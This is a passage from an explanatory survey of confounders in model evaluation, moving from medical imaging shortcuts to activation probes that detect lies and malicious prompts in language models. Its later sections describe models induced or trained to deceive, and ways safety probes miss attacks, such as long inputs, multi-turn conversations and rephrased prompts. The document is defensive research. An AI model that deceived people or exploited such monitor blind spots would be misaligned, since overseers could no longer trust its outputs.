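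The medical imaging results are less clear. Ten models for detecting eye disease in diabetics differed more in AUC on a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). Ten models for skin conditions differed by more than sampling noise on only one skin type (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

A performance gap, or the lack of one, applies only to the trained model that was tested. To claim that a training method produces reliance on the confounder, a researcher has to train models with several seeds and report how much the gap varies between them.

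### Varying how strongly a model encodes the confounder

If a gap between strata comes from reliance on age, then making the model represent age more or less strongly should change the gap. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Add a second output to the disease classifier, which predicts the patient's age from the same internal features.
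2. Train many versions. In some, training rewards features that help to predict age, and in others it penalises them.
3. Freeze each version's features, train a simple model to predict age from them, and record its average error in years.
4. Measure how much the rates of true and false positives change with age.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the results of steps 3 and 4 across the versions.

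If the correlation is negative, models that encode age better treat ages less equally. Brown and colleagues take this as the sign of a shortcut, which they define as an effect of the attribute (here, age) that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

They trained 125 versions of a classifier that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, then repeated this on altered training sets. In the original data, patients with fluid were about three years older on average than those without, and the correlation was −0.22 (p = 0.016). The correlation strengthened to −0.67 when they dropped cases to widen the age difference to 11 years, and was 0.12 and not significant when they balanced the ages. The test therefore responds correctly to an association deliberately added to the data.

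Brown and colleagues then applied it to a classifier of skin conditions. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients. The model encoded age strongly and missed acne more often in older people. Yet the correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.075), and they conclude that a shortcut does not seem to be the cause. They suggest that acne may look different in older people, or that the labels or images may be of lower quality.

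The contrast with the X-ray result is weaker than it looks from the p-values. The correlations of −0.22 and −0.18 differ by about 0.05, with a standard error of roughly 0.14, so the evidence for a shortcut is about equally weak in both cases. The safer reading is that encoding age explains little of the large acne gap. The method also tests only whether a shortcut is present, not how much harm it does, and it works only if training actually varied the encoding of age over a wide range.

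### Encoding a variable and using it

Many researchers stop after something like step 3, having shown that a model encodes age, sex or a speaker's name by predicting it from the model's internal features. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) note in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it is unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information, and they combine several checks, including resampled test sets, to study this.

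Brown and colleagues' X-ray models show that models can encode age equally well yet differ greatly in fairness. Among models whose features predicted age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured encoding, use and subgroup gaps on the same set of X-rays from 60,518 patients. To measure the use of an attribute, they subtracted from the features everything a linear model could predict from that attribute, retrained the classifier of X-ray findings, and recorded the fall in AUC.

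| Attribute | Encoding (AUC for predicting it) | Use (average fall in AUC for findings) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Under 0.001 |
| Race, Black or White | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The strength of an attribute's association with a finding explained about half of the variation in how much the classifier used that attribute, and it predicted use much better than encoding did. The gap in AUC between racial groups averaged 0.069, about 46 times the drop in AUC from removing race. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered AUC by 0.026 but did not narrow the gaps between sexes or age groups.

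The fall of 0.018 after removing traces of heart failure is no sign of a shortcut, because heart failure enlarges the heart and causes fluid to collect, and these effects are part of what the classifier is supposed to find. The removal was also incomplete, since a small neural network could still predict sex from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.97, and race with 0.91. Kim and colleagues repeated the removal for five attributes with a nonlinear method and got the same ranking, so the linear method probably did not produce the pattern. But a small fall in AUC does not rule out that race shifts the scores of individual patients, since such shifts can cancel out in an average.

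*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, by contrast, argues that encoding demographic information leads to gaps in fairness. It found substantial information about age, race and sex in the features of disease classifiers for chest X-rays, eyes and skin. A classifier can use an attribute only if its features encode it, so encoding is a reason to investigate. But Brown and colleagues' balanced data show that encoding alone is not enough to create a gap.

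Automated tools can blur the distinction. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) present a software package with more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts. They define a shortcut as information about an attribute that remains in the features once the label is known, which is a definition of encoding. They tested 12 of the methods on artificial data. Three always reported a shortcut when there was none, and four never found a planted one. They recommend relying on agreement between methods, and a rule that required at least seven of the 12 to agree gave no false alarms. Because three methods always report a shortcut and four never do, the rule in effect requires four of the other five to agree.

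### When it is legitimate to use the confounder

Proving that a classifier relies on the confounder does not show that the reliance is a fault. Veitch and colleagues write that each analyst has to judge whether a dependence is spurious for a particular use. They also prove that an invariant classifier is not always the best choice for unknown future conditions, because it discards every feature that the confounder affects, including those that would help under all conditions.

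The standard example is age in dementia, which is much more common at 85 than at 60. A tool that estimates a patient's risk would be worse if it ignored age. Brown and colleagues make the same point about sex and breast cancer. But as in the earlier Alzheimer's example, age is a confounder if the tool is meant to add to what the doctor already knows.

A classifier can also give age the wrong weight, even when age is a legitimate predictor. Suppose 75% of the people over 80 in a speech collection have dementia, because the researchers recruited patients from memory clinics, but only 20% of the over-80s who will use the tool have it. The odds are 3 to 1 in the collection and 1 to 4 in practice, so a classifier that learned the collection's rate overstates the odds twelvefold for every speaker over 80. A better design trains the speech model on data balanced for age, then combines its output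 with the person's actual age and the dementia rate at that age among the tool's users.

Some people still object to using age. Even with correct rates, the tool requires stronger evidence in the voice to detect early dementia in a person of 50 than in a person of 85, so it will miss more of the younger patients. Brown and colleagues warn that a model can give an attribute too much weight at the expense of direct evidence, and that the errors fall on atypical patients, such as men with breast cancer. Those who favour using age can reply that ignoring it causes more errors in total. Tests of reliance cannot determine whether to prefer fewer errors overall or a more equal distribution of them.

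Symptoms in COVID-19 raise a different problem because the disease causes them, so a classifier that detects coughs is using real evidence of infection. When Coppock and colleagues matched infected and uninfected people on symptoms, they removed part of the disease's own effect on the voice along with the effect of recruitment. That suited a tool meant to improve on asking people how they feel. Coughs would be a fair cue for a system used where nobody can ask about symptoms, but their value as evidence would still change with the season as other causes of coughing became more or less common.

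A tool that follows a known patient over time can legitimately use the patient's identity. A random split is still the wrong way to test it, as Varoquaux and Saeb's group agree in the exchange printed by Little and colleagues. The split trains the model on recordings made after the one it has to classify, so the training data may include a relapse that had not yet happened when the test recording was made.

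Such a tool can still score well without detecting anything. If patients' conditions have not changed since the previous visit in 90% of cases, a tool that repeats the last diagnosis is right 90% of the time. The patient's previous label is then the confounder, and the conflicting cases are the visits at which the condition has changed. A clinic buys the tool to detect those changes, so its accuracy on those visits should be reported separately.

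## Lie detectors and safety filters for language models tested by confounder

As a language model reads or writes a text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, and it recomputes the list at every layer. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on them, usually a logistic regression:

probability = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, often averaged over the tokens of a response. The weights w and b are learned, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A probe takes very little extra compute because the model already computes its activations. Having a second, equally capable model check every conversation could double the cost, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

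A probe trained to detect lies can learn any difference between the lies and honest answers in its training data, and the usual ways of collecting lies introduce many differences besides honesty.

### When every lie follows an instruction to lie

The easiest way to get lies with known labels is to ask a model for them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe. The researcher enters the same factual statement twice as the model's reply, once after a prompt to pretend to be honest and once after a prompt to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell the two apart without seeing the last five tokens, so it cannot rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. The label therefore records only which instruction the model was given. Because the data contain no cases where the instruction and the honesty of the reply conflict,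 such as a lie that nobody requested, researchers cannot tell from them whether the probe detects lies or instructions.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes with different prompt pairs, facts, layers and choices of token. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC on Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B, while the facts explained 2.5% and 4.5%. These shares depend partly on how widely they varied each factor, and on Gemma they compared only three layers. They conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive rather than particular content. But the result would look much the same if each probe had picked up the theme or wording of its training prompt.

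The standard prompt pair gave an AUC of 0.374 on a test in which the model is under pressure to misstate facts it knows. A pair about lying under pressure raised the AUC to 0.697. But Natarajan and colleagues found that pair by trying every pair on the test data, so 0.697 is a ceiling, and a developer should expect a lower score.

Holding out topics does not remove a confounder that all the topics share. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) had an AUC of 1.000 on each of the other two. But all the lies used the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

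A more direct test applies the probe to lies that nobody requested. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios that either told it to deceive or only gave it a reason to. Probes trained and tested on instructed deception had an AUC of 1.000, which is unsurprising because the instruction determines the label. On spontaneous deception, the best probe trained on instructed deception had an AUC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for one trained on spontaneous cases. Training on spontaneous deception and testing on instructed deception gave an AUC of 0.999.

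We would expect this asymmetry if instructed data contain an extra cue that is missing elsewhere. Luikham suggests other explanations, including that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained on it carries over better. Results were worse on a finer test, in which a probe trained on instructed data had to separate fabrication, omission and honesty. On the spontaneous data, it recognised 99.5% of honest responses, but only 39.3% of omissions and 16.4% of fabrications. Its UAR of 52% is above the 33% expected by chance, but the probe would be of little use for catching fabrications. Another language model labelled the spontaneous cases. Luikham checked 120 of its ratings by hand and agreed with 82% to 85% of them.

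### Nearly nine thousand answers in and out of character

The fullest confounder test of lie detectors is *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026). It uses system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to make a model play one of 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered yes-or-no questions in a short sentence, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character. Von Klinski and colleagues kept the 1,486 questions that all three models answered correctly as assistants and wrongly in character, which gave 8,916 responses.

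They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because a user receives the same false content whether or not the character believes it. A model playing a flat-earther therefore lies when it calls the Earth flat, although one could object that the character is sincere. The character's beliefs are a confounder only if the detector is meant to catch false content.

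In the first test, the probe scores each answer in the conversation that produced it. Every true answer follows the assistant's prompt and every false one follows a character's, so a probe could separate them perfectly by the prompt alone. In the second test, both answers to a question follow the same character's prompt, so the prompt no longer distinguishes them. For example, a sentence saying the Moon landing happened and one saying it was staged on a film set both follow an instruction to be a conspiracy theorist.

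The shared prompt reverses two other cues, though. A model playing a conspiracy theorist is more likely to produce the false answer, and only the false answer complies with the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore built three further sets, in each of which the true answer always conflicts with one cue:

- **Likelihood** (200 answers). The conversation is a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, and most of the earlier answers in it are wrong, so the model is more likely to answer the next question wrongly too.
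- **Persona belief** (200 answers). The prompt describes a character who privately believes a false sum, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree.
- **Compliance** (400 answers). The prompt demands, for example, square brackets. The correct number appears in round brackets and a wrong number in square ones.

They tested eight probes from earlier work, one of them in two versions, and a new probe of their own. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers as the positive class. The third column of scores comes from a control in which both answers follow the ordinary assistant's prompt.

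| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared character prompt | Shared assistant prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.766 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
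| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.881 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
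| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.090 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe's score falls from 0.901 to 0.328 when the answers share a character's prompt. The score of the probe trained on true and false replies to one prompt drops only from 0.906 to 0.901. This is expected, because the prompt never predicted the label in that probe's training data.

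Moving a true answer into a conspiracy theorist's conversation also puts it where the model did not write it, and this alone might confuse a probe. The control addresses this by using a prompt where the false answers are out of place instead. In this crossed design, the same true and false answers appear under both prompts, so a probe that responded only to truth would score about the same under each, as the new probe does. The "Did you lie?" probe scores 0.991 when the prompt favours the true answer and 0.328 when it favours the false one. Another probe shows the opposite pattern, scoring 0.602 and 0.824 respectively, so likelihood and compliance cannot explain every result.

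On the compliance set, eight of the nine earlier rows are below 0.5, and seven are below 0.2. The exception is at 0.956, but that probe ranks answers backwards on several of the tests, including the first, where it scores 0.196. With its sign reversed, it would score 0.804 on the first test and 0.044 on compliance, much like the others.

### What a score below chance shows

If these probes had scored 0.5 on compliance, the result would have been hard to interpret. Bracketed sums look nothing like most of the training data, and a probe that detects no relevant signal in them ranks the answers at random. A probe could also score 0.5 even if it relied on compliance, provided that truth and compliance affected it equally strongly in opposite directions.

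An AUC of 0.070 is too far below chance to be explained by a missing signal. With 200 true and 200 false answers, a random ranking has a standard error of about 0.03, so 0.070 is some 15 standard errors below chance. The sums follow templates and are not fully independent, but that could hardly account for so large a gap. The activations must contain something that separates the two kinds of answer well, and the probe must depend on it. Since compliance is the exact opposite of truth in this set, an AUC of 0.070 for truth is an AUC of 0.930 for compliance.

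The inference holds only if the researcher fixed the probe's direction beforehand on other data and nothing in the procedure itself pushes scores below chance, as pooling leave-one-out scores does. Even then, the cue could be anything that accompanies compliance in the test, such as brackets that match the ones in the prompt.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why researchers can't infer from a below-chance score, as some have, that a deceptive model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. In the experiment, a prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies learns from data in which the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, which Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing". In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite, so the probe's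 AUC for the truth and its AUC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1, whatever happens inside the model.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it deceived every rival. On conversations with rivals, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the true bit. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, which a developer may not have. The bit also appears in the prompt, so the probe may be detecting a retained copy of it, and the result is little evidence of what the model "believes".

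A classifier can have this problem and still score well on aligned cases. In a version with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were both right on every held-out conversation with an ally, yet scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Training on allies doesn't always lead to the wrong cue. For two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. As with the Canadian parliament, training data without conflicting cases don't determine how the classifier will handle such cases.

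### Adding the missing cases to the training data

Von Klinski and colleagues train their new probe on simple true and false statements, plus questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. For example, the prompt might require "No" when the model is asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both answers, labelled by whether they are correct. These questions supply the missing cases in which truth and compliance conflict, but they make up only a third of the data. In the other two thirds, truth and compliance still coincide, if a true statement counts as complying with a request for a fact.

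With the conflicting cases added to the training data, the AUC rose from 0.885 to 0.976 under the shared character prompt and from 0.105 to 1.000 on compliance. The new probe was also trained on one more subject than the old one, but a version trained without that subject did equally well, so the conflicting cases probably explain the improvement.

Von Klinski and colleagues say the perfect scores on the three confounder sets are not very surprising, because they designed the training data to separate truth from those cues. The character prompts are a better test of the probe, since its training data included no characters. On Gemma 3, the new probe averaged 0.900 under the shared prompt but scored only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The probe trained on replies to one prompt had a higher average, at 0.934.

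A probe can also pass all three sets and still fail elsewhere. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but 0.171 under the shared character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that more confounders probably remain to be found. One candidate applies only to this probe, which reads the activations where the model answers the follow-up question. A model told to be a flat-earther may answer that question in character and disown the statement that the Earth is round. The confounder sets might well miss this, because the private belief they describe is about a sum and the model need not act on it. Following a rule about brackets may also be a poor proxy for playing a role.

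### Lies and honest answers in the same words

Sometimes the wording of a reply is enough to predict its label. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by four openly available models, includes a part in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has been shown to know it. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, found that 125 of Llama's 139 lies in this part were denials of knowledge, while few of its honest responses were. A confounder-only baseline that checks whether the reply denies knowledge, and uses no activations, has an AUC of 0.916.

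They then built a matched test from the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. One family of detectors compares activations from deceptive and honest role-play. On the matched replies, at Llama's middle layer, every detector in this family scored within the range that covered 95% of 1,000 random directions, so these detectors had mostly been tracking the words of a denial.

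A second kind of detector did somewhat better. Al Zami and colleagues built it by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. Because only the replies were matched, a difference in the subjects of the questions could account for some of this success.

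### Filters for malicious prompts

Probes and small text classifiers can also screen what users send to a model. Researchers often train them on malicious prompts from one set of sources and harmless prompts from another, which makes the source a nested confounder.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on pairs of such collections and got accuracies above 98% on held-out prompts from the same pair. The accuracy of a probe on Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4% to 0.5% and 0.4% on two unseen malicious collections, but was 94.6% on an unseen harmless one. The probe was classifying nearly all unfamiliar prompts as harmless, which an accuracy averaged over the three collections would have hidden.

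A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original pairs. As with the mouse skulls, a near-tie with the probes does not prove that they use the same cue. Wang and colleagues got stronger evidence by having a language model replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt and keep the phrasing, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts. When the language model then rephrased them, accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on one collection rose from 20.6% to 96.0%. The prompts were harmless both times, so the phrasing must have made most of the difference. Alarming words also had an effect. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

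With more than two sources, a researcher can hold out one at a time. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, some attacks and some ordinary. For a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 in standard cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. On three other models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Eleven of the datasets contain only one class, so recognising the dataset is often enough to know the label. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, but this shows only that the activations encode the source. Among datasets with a real mix of both classes, where the source reveals less about the label, the loss was no smaller, at 12.5 points of accuracy. Removing 14 features that appeared to be specific to particular datasets changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that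 such features cause the gap. Poor coverage is a plausible alternative explanation, since a held-out dataset may contain attacks unlike any in the training data.

In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) separates some of these factors with a synthetic dataset. A prompt injection is text that tries to override the instructions an application has given its model. Akhi wrote harmless and malicious instructions for the same positions in a document. A baseline that sees only the position is right 54.4% of the time, so position is nearly useless as a cue. A text classifier trained on these data was 100% accurate on a random split, but 70.1% of the test prompts in that split began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

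When Akhi held out three types of attack, accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with 66.0% for labelling every prompt malicious. UAR is a fairer measure, and it was 80%: the classifier caught 65.7% of attacks and passed 94.3% of harmless prompts. In a repeat of the experiment, every attack it missed belonged to a type held out of training.

Adding 24 examples of two held-out types to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining examples of those types and the harmless prompts from 66.7% to 96.5%. It also created a new confounder. The training data had no harmless prompts written in the same unusual forms, so the form itself became a sign of malice. On new harmless prompts in one of those forms, accuracy dropped from 92.0% to 9.3%. The 96.5% figure didn't reflect this problem because the test set had no harmless prompts in those forms either.

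### Long inputs and long conversations

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the errors of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, separately by length and type of input. The table gives error rates for some of these probes, in per cent.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
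| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 0.5 |
| Attention (learned weighting of tokens) | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 0.0 |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 1.17 |
| Attention over short windows | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 1.23 |
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20 parts | 9.51 | 0.0 | 20.85 | 82.14 |

Except in the third row, the probes trained on no long inputs, so they could not have learned to use length as a cue to the label. Their failures on long attacks are failures to generalize to a new stratum, as when a classifier is trained on one microphone and tested on another. Training on long inputs fixed most of these failures but took 22 times the resources, and scoring short windows of text did nearly as well without long training inputs. Every probe in the table also missed at least a fifth of the attacks in multi-turn conversations, even though the training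 data included such conversations, so a lack of examples cannot fully explain those misses.

A single summary figure would have hidden much of this. Kramár and colleagues combine all errors into one weighted rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By that measure, the attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks has an error rate of only 3.53%. Results on attacks alone would also be misleading, since the last probe in the table caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long harmless inputs.

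Some probes work on unfamiliar data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could do serious harm. In their first artificial examples, particular words predicted the label too well, so they generated the data in stages and removed examples that a word-counting classifier could label from words such as "trivial". Their preferred probe, trained only on the artificial data, had an average AUC above 0.95 on four datasets from other sources, though they had also used those datasets to choose between types of probe. The same language model had labelled the training and test data, and they had dropped ambiguous cases from both, so the test was probably easier than real use. At a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught 43% of the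 high-stakes ones, and the best language model they compared it with caught 55%.
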